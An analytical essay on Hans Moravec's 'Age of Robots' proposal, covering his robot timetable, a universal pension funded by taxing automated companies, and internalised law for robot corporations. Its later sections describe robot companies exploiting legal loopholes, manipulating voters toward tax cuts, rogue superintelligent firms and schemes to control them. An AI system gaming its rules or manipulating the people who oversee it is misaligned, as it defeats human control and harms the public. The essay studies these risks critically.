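# Moravec's Age of Robots: an automated economy, a retired humanity and laws for robot companies

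## What did Moravec mean by the Age of Robots?

In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the term "Age of Robots" for a coming period in which machines do all productive work while humans still hold legal power on Earth. Companies with no human employees grow the food, make the goods and carry out the research. People vote, consume and otherwise do as they please. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) combines a forecast of robot technology with two proposals: a universal pension, paid from taxes on the automated companies, and internalised law, meaning law built into the companies' motives so that they do not want to break it.

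Moravec, who made the forecast, built robots and knew how badly they worked. *Hans P. Moravec*, the curriculum vitae on his university web page, lists a first robot at the age of ten, made from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, and a Stanford doctorate in 1980 for a camera-equipped machine that took about five hours to get through an obstacle course. From 1980 to 2005 he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where his group developed occupancy grids, maps that divide a space into cells and accumulate evidence on whether each cell is empty. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a maker of self-navigating industrial vehicles. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he recalled that customers routinely rejected robots that, after a month of faultless work, wedged themselves in corners, rolled over employees' feet or fell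 down stairs, but forgave a failure after six months.

Most of the technical forecast predates the essay. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described the same four stages of robot, one per decade from 2000 to 2040, ending with machines able to run companies and do research without humans. He wrote little about what would happen to people. Production moves into the solar system to use its resources, humans stay behind on a nature preserve subsidised from space, and the paper closes with a long scene in which a robot surgeon transfers a patient's mind into a computer. Moravec did not address who would pay whom, or what would keep the machines within the law, until 1993.

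*Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* came out in November 1998, though it is usually cited as 1999. *ROBOT*, the book's web supplement (Moravec, 1998), lists "The Age of Robots" as chapter 5, between "Universal Robots" and "The Age of Mind". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec described its subject as how people might create "tame" superintelligences and induce them to protect and support us, "for a while". He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children and believed we should give them every advantage, then bow out when we had nothing more to contribute. The Age of Robots was his plan for a comfortable but temporary retirement before that exit.

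Reviewers found that the book kept the economic side of the essay. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) said the retirement could begin as early as 2050 and described automated corporations that people own only nominally. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review for the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, Case (2000) found Moravec's account of the first stages of the age far more interesting than the exotic physics of the closing chapters.

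### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based his dates on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. He started from the fact that computers could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems by 1965, yet the robots of the early 1970s took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. In his view, we reason badly but didn't notice because nothing else reasoned at all until computers arrived. Other writers later named this observation Moravec's paradox. If his explanation is right, most of the brain's computing goes to perception and movement, so the eye is a sensible place to start measuring.

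Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the calculation in full. The human retina reports on about a million small patches of the image, and it checks each patch for an edge or a movement about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs roughly 100 computer instructions to make one such check. So:

1,000,000 patches × 10 checks per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

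That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). An instruction is a basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the shaky part of Moravec's estimate. In 1993 he put the brain at ten trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS, but by the end of the decade he had raised this to 100 million MIPS. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The *Scientific American* version uses weight. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier than the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina, which gives 75 million MIPS, and Moravec rounded this up to 100 million.

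The estimate depends heavily on how the retina is scaled up to the brain. In 1998 Moravec gave neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only a thousand, which would make the brain worth one million MIPS. Different ways of scaling up the same retina therefore disagree by a factor of a hundred. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, himself called the scaling "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

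Moravec did check his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. That made it equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one thirtieth efficiency. But nobody has measured that efficiency, and one thirtieth is just the number that makes the two estimates agree, so I don't think the comparison adds much support.

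Computer power was growing so fast that the error affects Moravec's forecast less than its size suggests. In 1993 he estimated that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, or doubled every two years. At that pace, a hundredfold mistake about the brain shifts the date by about thirteen years. By the late 1990s he saw power doubling every year, which would cut the shift to under seven years. He could therefore multiply his estimate for the brain by ten and still expect a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2030.

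Moravec argued from history that robots' abilities would grow with computing power. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because researchers used falling prices to get cheaper machines and more of them. Power then climbed to 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots began to drive across the country and find their way down office corridors. In an exchange published with the 1998 paper, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that many AI researchers blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge they had to encode. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect ability to track computing power. Moravec answered that the piece was a popular book chapter and that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them".

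### Four generations of universal robots

Moravec expected engineers to build a human-level mind by retracing animal evolution, adding a few abilities at a time to a universal robot, rather than by writing one from scratch. A universal robot is a mass-produced, general-purpose machine that does different physical jobs by running different programs, much as a personal computer handles different data tasks. The table gives the 1993 dates and figures, with the processing power from the 1999 article alongside.

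| Generation | Dates (1993) | Power (1993) | Power (1999) | New ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS, reptile-class | 5,000 MIPS | General-purpose perception, handling of objects and movement |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS, mammal-class | 100,000 MIPS | Learning from its own successes and failures |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS, primate-class | 5 million MIPS | Simulating the world before acting |
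| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS, human-class | 100 million MIPS | Reasoning |

The 1993 figure for the fourth generation looks too low, likely because of a missing zero. It is below the essay's own estimate of 10 million MIPS for a human brain, and the rest of the column rises about thirtyfold per decade, which would put this figure at around 30 million. The 1999 figures don't have this problem, and the timetable still ends with human-level robots by 2040. Its start slipped, though, and by 2003 Moravec expected the first universal robots perhaps by 2020.

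To see how the generations differ, suppose a kitchen robot keeps banging its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef. A first-generation robot goes on banging it until the owner clears a space or the software company sends a fix. In a second-generation robot, every step of the program has alternatives, such as chopping with the other hand, and each alternative has a numerical weight. Conditioning modules, simple components that score outcomes as good or bad, lower the weight of actions that preceded a collision and raise the weight of those that preceded a job well done. After enough collisions, the robot switches hands. A third-generation robot rehearses the meal many times in simulation before it touches the beef, and will probably get it right on the first physical attempt.

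The fourth generation adds the ability to plan from a stated purpose. Moravec took the method from Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, described the robot's situation in sentences of logic, then searched for a proof that some sequence of actions would produce the requested result. On a 0.1 MIPS computer, it could handle a few blocks. Moravec expected far more powerful computers to do the same with real-world detail, using facts from the robot's simulator. Without needing a specific rule about bathtubs, a robot told that water is running in one would add the flow to its simulation, predict the overflow and go to turn off the tap.

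Its owner could then give it very general instructions. Moravec's examples were "earn a living", "make more robots" and "make a smarter robot", each of which the machine would "compile" into a detailed program. His economic argument depends on this ability. A firm full of third-generation robots still needs people to decide what to make, whom to buy from and what to do when a product stops selling. A machine that can turn "earn a living" into purchases, designs and sales can do that work too. The firm then becomes a robot company, a corporation with no human staff that is run by machine intelligence, owns property, makes contracts and pays tax. Once machines can carry out "make a smarter robot", they also design their own successors.

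By the 1993 dates, third-generation robots should be at work in late 2026. General-purpose household robots are still rare, and the home robot most people know is a vacuum cleaner. AI took on reasoning and office work first. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, now write software, carry out research tasks and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. They learned to do this largely from text and computer tasks, without the robot-tuned simulators that Moravec thought would ground machine reasoning in the physical world.

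Moravec was more accurate in 1998, when he compared computing power to water rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Case had also noticed a problem with the order in which Moravec expected jobs to disappear. In the book, robots start in the lowest-paid jobs and push people upwards, but computers in 2000 were already taking work from middle managers and skilled production workers. On present evidence, a software company could operate without any employees well before a bricklaying company could.

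### Short run, medium run, long run

Moravec divided the consequences into three periods. The short run, which he labelled "early 2000s", is about displaced workers. Robots take over so much labour that shorter hours cannot spread the remaining work, and people without wages cannot buy what the robots make. He proposed the universal pension to solve this problem. But a pension that supports nearly everyone requires nearly complete automation, which his own timetable places no earlier than the 2030s, so the short run is best understood as a transition over the first decades of the century.

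The Age of Robots proper is the medium run, "around 2050". Humans no longer work, robot companies compete for customers in a retired population, and human voters set the taxes and the laws. Moravec's legal controls for this period are internalised law and police clauses that oblige lawful companies to act together against one that breaks the rules. He would also require anyone who wants to grow beyond broad human bounds, for instance by conversion into a robot, to give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth.

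In the long run, "2100 and beyond", the centre of activity moves into space. By then, companies have sent research divisions to the asteroids, where they have plentiful energy and are far from Earth's taxes. Some of these divisions outlive their parent firms. They and the converted humans become what Moravec called Exes, which are free of human law and can redesign themselves. On Earth, humanity's retirement continues for as long as the arrangements supporting it last.

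## How would people live when robots do all the work?

In earlier waves of automation, shorter working hours eventually solved the problem of lost jobs. Moravec wrote that during the industrial revolution, factory machines left millions of home workers competing for too few jobs. After difficult political changes, working hours fell by about half, so employers needed more workers and wages rose. He didn't think this would work with robots, because the average working day would have to shrink to almost nothing.

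People could still sell services to one another, and Moravec expected almost everyone to end up amusing other people while robots ran the "primary industries", such as farming and manufacturing. But people in such an economy would run out of money. Today a factory worker buys a ticket to a comedy show, the comedian spends the money on food and clothes, and the farms and factories pay it out again as wages. If a robot replaces the factory worker, the factory no longer pays that wage, and the robot doesn't buy tickets. The comedian still has to buy food, so money flows into the primary industries and stays there. Prices fall because production costs less and customers are poorer. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can pay for.

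Moravec then corrected this picture, because companies have owners, who still collect dividends however few people work there. Owners buy goods and hire entertainers, so some money comes back. The result resembles feudal society, with robots in place of serfs and shares in place of land. Everyone else makes a living by serving the owners or by trading with people who do.

### Shares or pensions

Moravec considered two ways to spread the owners' income. James Albus, head of the automation division at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested one in the early 1980s, in which trusts would own the automated industries and every citizen would hold stock in the trusts. Most people would live on the dividends, and anyone who squandered the stock could work for others.

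Moravec's universal pension would instead grow out of the American social security system. That system moves money from current workers to current retirees, though its founders presented it as a fund that saved up wages for retirement. Moravec expected the government to subsidise it from general taxes once the baby-boom generation retired and left too few workers to pay. Company taxes would then already be funding pensions, and the government could expand the subsidy gradually. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that the system would retire workers displaced by automation at younger and younger ages, until the retirement age reached birth. He favoured redistribution "despite my free-market reflexes", since he saw no point in rewarding people for working harder when even their best work could not match the machines'.

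To compare the arrangements, suppose 100 people live in a fully automated economy that produces 100 units of goods a year, each selling for 1. Ten of the people own all the companies, and nobody earns a wage.

| Arrangement | Income of each of the 90 non-owners | Income of each of the 10 original owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No transfers | 0 | 10 |
| 50% tax on companies, shared equally among all 100 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
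| Equal shareholding | 1 | 1 |

The tax raises 50, which pays everyone 0.5. The owners split the remaining 50, so each gets 5 on top of the pension.

The pensions return to the companies as sales. Suppose, in addition, that each owner can use only 3 units a year, however rich. Without transfers, the companies sell 30 units and the other 70 pile up in warehouses. With the tax, the non-owners also spend their 45, and sales rise to 75. With equal shares, everyone spends 1 and the companies sell all 100.

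The circulation argument shows that a pension could keep going year after year, but it doesn't give the owners a reason to want the tax. The companies pay out 50, and to get 45 of it back they have to hand over 45 units of goods, so somebody still has to make them pay.

Distributing shares may not be a lasting remedy, because people can sell them and ownership could concentrate again after a generation or two. A pension entitlement avoids this problem because nobody can sell it, but a government can cut it.

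### Voters and footloose companies

Moravec relied on voters to make the companies pay. He thought that the majority, with more free time, better communications and more democracy than commoners had ever had, would not put up with a small class of hereditary owners. Social democracies already tended to raise the incomes of the poorest as high as the economy could support, and a robot economy could support high incomes. He expected that by the middle of the century the voters' main job would be to protect their retirement benefits, and that robots would not have the vote.

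Moravec expected large countries to become less important and small communities, which he called tribes, to collect and share out more of the taxes, while robot companies operated worldwide. He thought tribes would learn "modesty of expectation", because one that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away and lose its revenue, much as earlier tribes had exhausted the land that fed them.

Tax competition could push pensions well below a modest level. Many firms today tolerate high taxes to be near skilled workers, but a robot company needs no workers, and Moravec expected poorer countries to attract industry with lower taxes for this reason. Suppose the community in the example charges 50% and a neighbour offers 40%. If moving costs nothing, every company leaves and the first community's pension falls from 0.5 to zero. To get the companies back, it has to undercut the neighbour with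 a rate of, say, 30%, and the neighbour then has to respond with another cut. Tax rates stop falling only when moving becomes expensive or the communities agree on a minimum. Moravec likewise told Blair that the plan would take "a little bit of human collusion", with international rules, perhaps under something like the UN or the World Bank, making a robot company pay tax to the people of whatever country it settled in.

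Economic growth would also ease much of the pressure. If output in the example rose from 100 to 10,000, a 1% tax would pay everyone 1 unit, as much as equal shareholding did before. A community could then lose most of the tax competition and still support its members, as long as essentials hadn't become more expensive.

### The Gulf and Switzerland

Moravec's main evidence that people can live well without working was the Gulf states. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had spread their oil wealth among their citizens within a generation, through free health care and education, undemanding government jobs and outright welfare. He wrote that most citizens seemed happy simply to live their lives. In the interview, he said of Kuwait and the Emirates that "almost everybody is rich there".

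That is only true if we leave out the foreign workers, who outnumber citizens in both countries and do the work that robots would do in Moravec's plan. His essay acknowledges their part, and the comparison is a reasonable test of whether citizens can enjoy idleness. But it counts against him on whether a society will share its wealth with everyone who lives there, since most residents work and have no claim on the oil money. The Gulf states also sell their oil to the rest of the world, whereas a fully automated world has no outside customers, and it was ruling families, not voters, who decided to share the money.

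His other model was Switzerland, where generous welfare and Italian immigrant labour had spared many citizens the most unpleasant jobs. He credited Swiss comfort with keeping the peace between language groups, even when the First World War set German and French speakers against each other, and he thought Western democracies might become "lazier Switzerlands". Switzerland may be good evidence that comfortable people fight less. But most Swiss citizens work, as he noted, and their taxes help pay for the state, so the country offers little evidence of how a government treats people whose work it doesn't need, and the oil states are a better guide.

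### A state that doesn't need its citizens' work

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, treat the oil states as a warning. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power, by voting or by revolt. A government with plenty of oil money needs taxpayers less, so it has less reason to build schools or help people earn a living. AI that can do all work would almost entirely remove the financial reason to look after people.

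Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine expect the curse to take hold as AI companies come to provide a share similar to oil's. Moravec's pension requires robot companies to provide nearly all government revenue.

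They also doubt that an automated economy needs ordinary customers. Companies can sell land, energy, computing power and robots to one another, to governments and to a few rich people with large ambitions, such as settling Mars. In the example, the ten owners could have the robots build a rocket instead of leaving 70 units in a warehouse. This removes the one commercial reason the owners might have had to support a pension.

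Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, object to redistribution more directly. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes depends on their productivity and cooperation. If citizens live on government payments instead, the state gains economic leverage over them. The pension would therefore solve the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state, just as the state needed them less. Today soldiers and police officers can also limit what a government does to its people by refusing orders, but machines may replace them too. Elections might continue but have less and less effect.

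Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through shares or a basic income but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Moravec would probably have accepted this, since he wanted a comfortable retirement for humanity and did not expect it to stay in charge. In absolute disempowerment, which is much worse, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy. The 1% tax in the example would then be too little, because a pensioner could afford plenty of cheap gadgets but not a home.

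Norway is the best counterexample to these arguments. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service and a critical press before it found oil, and its public investment fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy did not. This supports Moravec's case, since he assumed that automation would arrive in working democracies. The fund also looks much like one of Albus's trusts. But around 70% of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults work, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state needs no workers.

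Some autocracies have also been generous. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share when they believe their survival depends on it. Drago and Laine accept this for the Gulf monarchies, but they expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolt hopeless, which would let a ruler take the benefits back.

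These arguments all depend on machines eventually replacing nearly all human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Moravec assumed it too. If progress stalls, people keep their bargaining power and don't need a universal pension. If it continues, Moravec's critics have found a serious gap in his plan. He explained why voters would want to defend the pension, but not why a state that no longer needed them would keep doing what they voted for.

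### A stake in AI

Drago and Laine's own proposal is closer to Albus's trusts than to a pension. In the short term they want developers to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. In the long term they want AI systems aligned to individual users, so that everyone controls part of the automated economy. Unlike a pensioner, someone with a productive AI has something to sell and can refuse to sell it. But this AI would have to compete with companies that own far more computing power.

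They are more doubtful about taxing AI companies to fund a basic income. A country that did so could fall behind rivals that left the companies more money to invest. This is the tax competition Moravec described, but with military and technological power at stake as well as revenue.

An AI company could also promise the public a share of its profits, without the need for a tax. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, originally limited its profits and planned to distribute anything above the limit to the world if its AI came to make up most of the economy. By April 2025, Drago and Laine were reporting that it was restructuring to remove the limit. A public share that depends on a company's goodwill is weaker than either remedy Moravec considered.

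### Labour's share in 2026

If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of income should fall. The economist Joel Prakken explains why in *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026). In the traditional model, when machinery becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 1% more of it per worker, so workers and owners keep the same shares of income. AI agents can substitute almost perfectly for some workers, so firms increase their use of AI proportionally more than its price falls, and the owners' share rises. In Moravec's fully automated economy, the owners' share would reach 100%.

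Labour's share of US income has reached record lows. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 53.0% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share had stayed between roughly 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of income across the whole economy in the same quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

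These figures don't show that AI caused the fall. Much of it came before AI agents existed, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and the loss of manufacturing jobs to cheaper countries among the causes. Opinions differ about the recent decline. In January, the analyst Robertson told Fortune (2026) that automation was replacing people and concentrating income. A September article in Fortune (2026) attributed the productivity gains behind the falling share to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending rather than AI.

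Tariffs also distort the official figure for labour's share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides workers' pay by a measure of output that includes taxes on production and imports, which go to neither workers nor owners. If wages are 60 and profits 40, labour's share is 60%. Add 5 in customs duties and it drops to 57%, although workers and owners still split the rest as before. After removing these taxes, Prakken found that labour's share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but had not fallen since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. His data end in the first quarter of 2026, so they don't rule out a later effect.

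Hours worked are a more direct test of Moravec's forecast, because if robots replaced workers across the economy, output would rise and hours would fall. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours outside farming rose by 0.2% and hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947. American workers are getting a smaller share of a growing output, but so far few have lost their jobs to machines.

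Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, likewise saw "relatively little displacement" in November 2026, though he noted signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors. He thought how the gains were shared would depend on competition. If AI becomes cheap and available everywhere, small businesses could prosper from it. But if a handful of companies dominate, more and more of the income will go to their owners.

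## How were robot companies to be kept serving people?

The universal pension pays out only while robot companies obey the people who tax them. Moravec wanted to secure that obedience by building laws into the companies' motives and by using outside pressure from taxes, customers, punishment and other companies. For the built-in laws, he started from the three laws that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov put in his robots' brains.

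### Asimov's three laws

Asimov worked out the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to stand by while one comes to harm. The Second Law makes it obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law makes it protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the others.

Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments about whether such rules could control real machines. Much of the trouble comes from how words are interpreted. In one story, a man orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, which is far stronger than he is, bends the bar and wrecks the control mechanism. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. A robot's designer can also narrow its definition of "human",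 so that the First Law protects fewer people.

Even clearly worded laws would leave the robot with hard decisions. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot called Robbie knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor. A robot that refused to hurt her at all would have let the tractor hit her. The Second Law also doesn't settle whether a robot should obey a child, a criminal or a decent person who doesn't understand what they are asking for.

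These gaps were useful to Asimov, who said the laws' 61 words were just ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with plots, but they are less useful to lawmakers. In *Asimov for Lawmakers*, De Cooman and Petit (2023) ask whether the many emerging AI laws that mention Asimov's three laws should do so, given that those three laws fail in his stories.

A further problem is that ordinary business routinely harms people, as when companies undercut rivals, evict tenants or close factories. The science fiction writer Robert Sawyer points out in *On Laws of Robotics* that the First Law would stop a robot from taking anyone's job. Moravec's robot companies take over all jobs, so a strict reading of the law would forbid the Age of Robots. Real company law is long partly because it has to specify which harms a business may cause and which it must avoid or pay for.

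Moravec therefore kept Asimov's idea but greatly expanded it. He asked for "an elaborate analog" of the three laws, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust provisions, with weights to settle conflicts between them. He doesn't appear to have turned against Asimov by the 1999 book, since the reviewers Case, The Futurist, Dewdney and Easton don't mention a break. Dewdney (1999), in *We, robots?*, found a "more bureaucratic" Moravec than in *Mind Children* (1988), and worried for a while that the libertarian had become an authoritarian. In his synopsis of the book, Moravec wrote that keeping superintelligences tame would take "advance planning and diligent maintenance", which fits the 1993 plan well.

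### How a company would come to want what the law wants

Moravec suggested giving a company the same kind of mind as a fourth-generation robot. Immensely powerful reasoning and simulation modules would make plans and predict their results. Much simpler conditioning modules, or a set of axioms in a "super-rational" company, would determine how desirable each result is. This split is attractive because people only have to get the simpler modules or axioms right and don't have to understand the planner.

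A human firm considering breaking the law can weigh the profit against the fine and the chance of getting caught. A robot company with internalised law would count the offence itself as bad, even if nobody found out. Moravec expected such companies to have no desire to cheat and to be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

Moravec gave no formula for the scoring, but an example using simple subtraction shows how it could work and how it could go wrong. Suppose a robot company makes fertiliser and must dispose of toxic waste. It scores each plan by subtracting penalties from profit, then picks the plan with the highest score. At first, the law penalises only companies that discharge waste into a river.

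| Plan | Profit | Penalty at first | Score at first | Penalty after correction | Score after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipe the waste into the river | 10 | 100 | −90 | 100 | −90 |
| Give it to a farm, where rain washes it into the river | 8 | 0 | 8 | 100 | −92 |
| Treat the waste | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The company rejects the pipe and chooses the farm, which breaks no rule because none mentions farms. Moravec wrote that companies might find "creative interpretations" of their laws, which would therefore need "a period of tuning" to bring them into line with their intended spirit. In this example, somebody notices the dead fish and extends the penalty to waste that reaches a river by any route. The farm plan's score drops to −92, so the company treats its waste.

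The size of each penalty matters as much as the wording. If the penalty for piping waste into the river were only 4, that plan would score 6, against 5 for treatment, and the company would break the law whenever that was more profitable. But a heavy penalty can stop useful work. Suppose the treatment plant has a 6% chance of leaking. The expected penalty is 6% of 100, or 6, which is more than the profit of 5, so the company stops making fertiliser. A company with all of corporate law built into it would have to balance thousands of provisions in this way.

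Moravec's account of simpler robots suggests that the tuning would be difficult. He expected the conditioning programs of second-generation robots to interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". Factories would have to screen the programs in simulation first, because a bad set could damage the robot or endanger the people testing it. To screen a company's motives the same way, engineers would have to simulate its customers, competitors and regulators, which would be much harder than simulating a kitchen.

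The planner's strength makes the problem worse, because a planner that can find any solution can also find any loophole. Moravec meant it as a recommendation when he wrote that a theorem prover with enough time will find a solution "of whatever generality, subtlety and deviousness is required", if one exists. *Asimov's Laws in 1942*, a slide from a talk, states that laws are inevitably ambiguous and require judges, and that nobody should want a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes.

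It is also doubtful that tuning would last only for "a period", because Moravec's companies survive by constantly inventing new products, and each product could create situations the law's authors never considered. The "diligent maintenance" in his later synopsis sounds more realistic.

### Pressure from outside

Moravec relied on economic pressure as well as motives. He expected taxes to be a company's biggest expense and human customers to be its main source of income. Common goods would be too cheap to earn much, so a company could pay its taxes only by inventing things that increasingly jaded customers wanted, such as robotic playmates or luxury trips around the solar system. Existing law gives companies no right to life, and one that failed to please its customers would go out of business. High taxes on large, hazardous plants on Earth would also encourage companies to do their riskiest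 research in space, away from people.

Governments could punish a company that misbehaved with fines, operating restrictions or dissolution. Moravec thought these penalties would still work when there was nobody to imprison, and if a company resisted, its opponents could buy force from other companies. Governments could also change a company's software before it did any harm. Human firms have no equivalent control, since a regulator can't directly reduce a chief executive's desire for profit. But governments would need access to the software and enough understanding of it to avoid adding a new loophole.

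Each of these measures requires a government with authority over the company. *Algorithmic Entities* (2021), by a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that this authority is already weak. Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American limited liability companies and of most types of legal entity in most countries. Such an entity can quickly switch to another jurisdiction's rules. Governments, particularly in the United States, can't determine who controls the entities they register, so they can't tell which are run by machines. Because jurisdictions compete for registrations, the paper concludes that it is virtually impossible for any of them to regulate algorithmic control. Competition between countries, which threatens the pension through taxes, would then threaten internalised law too, as companies could look for the country with the laxest version.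 The international rules that Moravec wanted for taxes would have to cover companies' motives as well.

Moravec accepted that, even with good laws, accident, unintended interactions or human malice could occasionally produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and "unpleasant goals". People could hardly subdue such a company themselves, so he proposed writing police clauses into the core law of every company. These would require lawful companies to act together against an outlaw by refusing it services or, if necessary, by using force. He suggested that the clauses might later grow into a planetary defence against threats from space.

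Police clauses work only while the lawful companies are together stronger than the outlaw. Nine companies can act against a tenth of equal size, but if the tenth has grown to 60% of the economy, the other nine have 40% between them and may well lose. Moravec's antitrust provisions would make overgrown companies split into competing ones and would limit collusion. The limits on collusion are in tension with the police clauses, because companies would have to cooperate closely enough to defeat an outlaw without forming a cartel, and the law would have to define the difference.

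Finally, Moravec would limit the powers that companies may sell to people. He thought that unaided humans could do little damage in a world of robot sentries, detectives and bodyguards, with physicians who could rebuild a victim from fragments or a digital recording. A person who could buy a robot's abilities would be more dangerous. A law that only stopped companies from committing violence themselves would still let them sell customers the means to commit it, so the built-in rules would have to cover sales too.

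### Servants without a vote

Robots would have no say in making these laws. Moravec saw neither precedent nor motive for letting them vote, and he thought the vote would be one of the very few advantages humans still had. The practical case for denying robots the vote is strong, because voters set the taxes, and machines that can build more machines could soon outnumber humans and vote the pension away. By contrast, *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, an essay on the legal status of artificial intellects, argues that the law can recognise them because it already recognises corporations, and that they would probably be model citizens because they would depend on the legal system for their rights. But even if the machines obeyed the law, a majority of them could still vote to lower the taxes that fund the pension.

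Moravec also expected "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage". Enslaving a human, he argued, takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance because the master has to suppress needs and motives the slave was born with, but builders can make a robot that enjoys the role. He thought nature had already done something similar with the worker castes of social insects and with mothers who sacrifice themselves for their young.

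The main objection is that willingness means little when the master has installed it. If somebody could engineer human babies to grow up as contented servants, no force would be necessary, but most people would be horrified, and Moravec's argument gives them no reason to be. He could reply that robots, unlike people, have no interests that count, but his 1999 book makes that reply hard to defend. According to Case, Moravec spends ten pages of it on how emotions such as fear, shame, joy, love and pain will appear in machines, and expects posterity to "welcome some of them into the land of the living". In *The Reference Library*, Easton (1999) described the robots in the same book as "programmed to be happy slaves".

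A better defence is that a robot which gets everything it wants isn't suffering, and that giving it a wish for freedom would only leave it wanting something it couldn't have. This is a fairly good reply to the charge of cruelty, but it doesn't address the complaint that one group has designed another to serve it, and to die gladly if the law requires.

### Steering the voters

The people who buy from robot companies also govern them as voters. Moravec predicted that companies competing for customers would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and use them to manipulate people with "subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". The superintelligences would be "just doing their job". He presented this as one way life with robots would change people, but didn't consider how it would affect a plan that depends on voters.

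Robot companies could do a lot of damage by influencing voters. A company that knows which message will sell someone a holiday can probably work out how to get the same person to vote for a tax cut. Suppose the fertiliser company could spend 1 on a campaign that lowers its taxes by 9. The plan earns 8, so the company would choose it, as it chose the farm plan, unless the law penalised it. People who see dead fish can demand a change in the law, but this loophole is harder to close because voters who now favour the tax cut see nothing to correct.

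A rule against manipulation is also hard to write, because every advertisement, lesson and helpful suggestion changes what somebody wants. Moravec told Blair that a robot could love its owner, in the sense that it would estimate what makes the owner happy and adjust its behaviour to make them happier. A robot that manipulated its owner would need much the same estimates. Asimov had already written about a mind-reading robot that went wrong by pleasing people.

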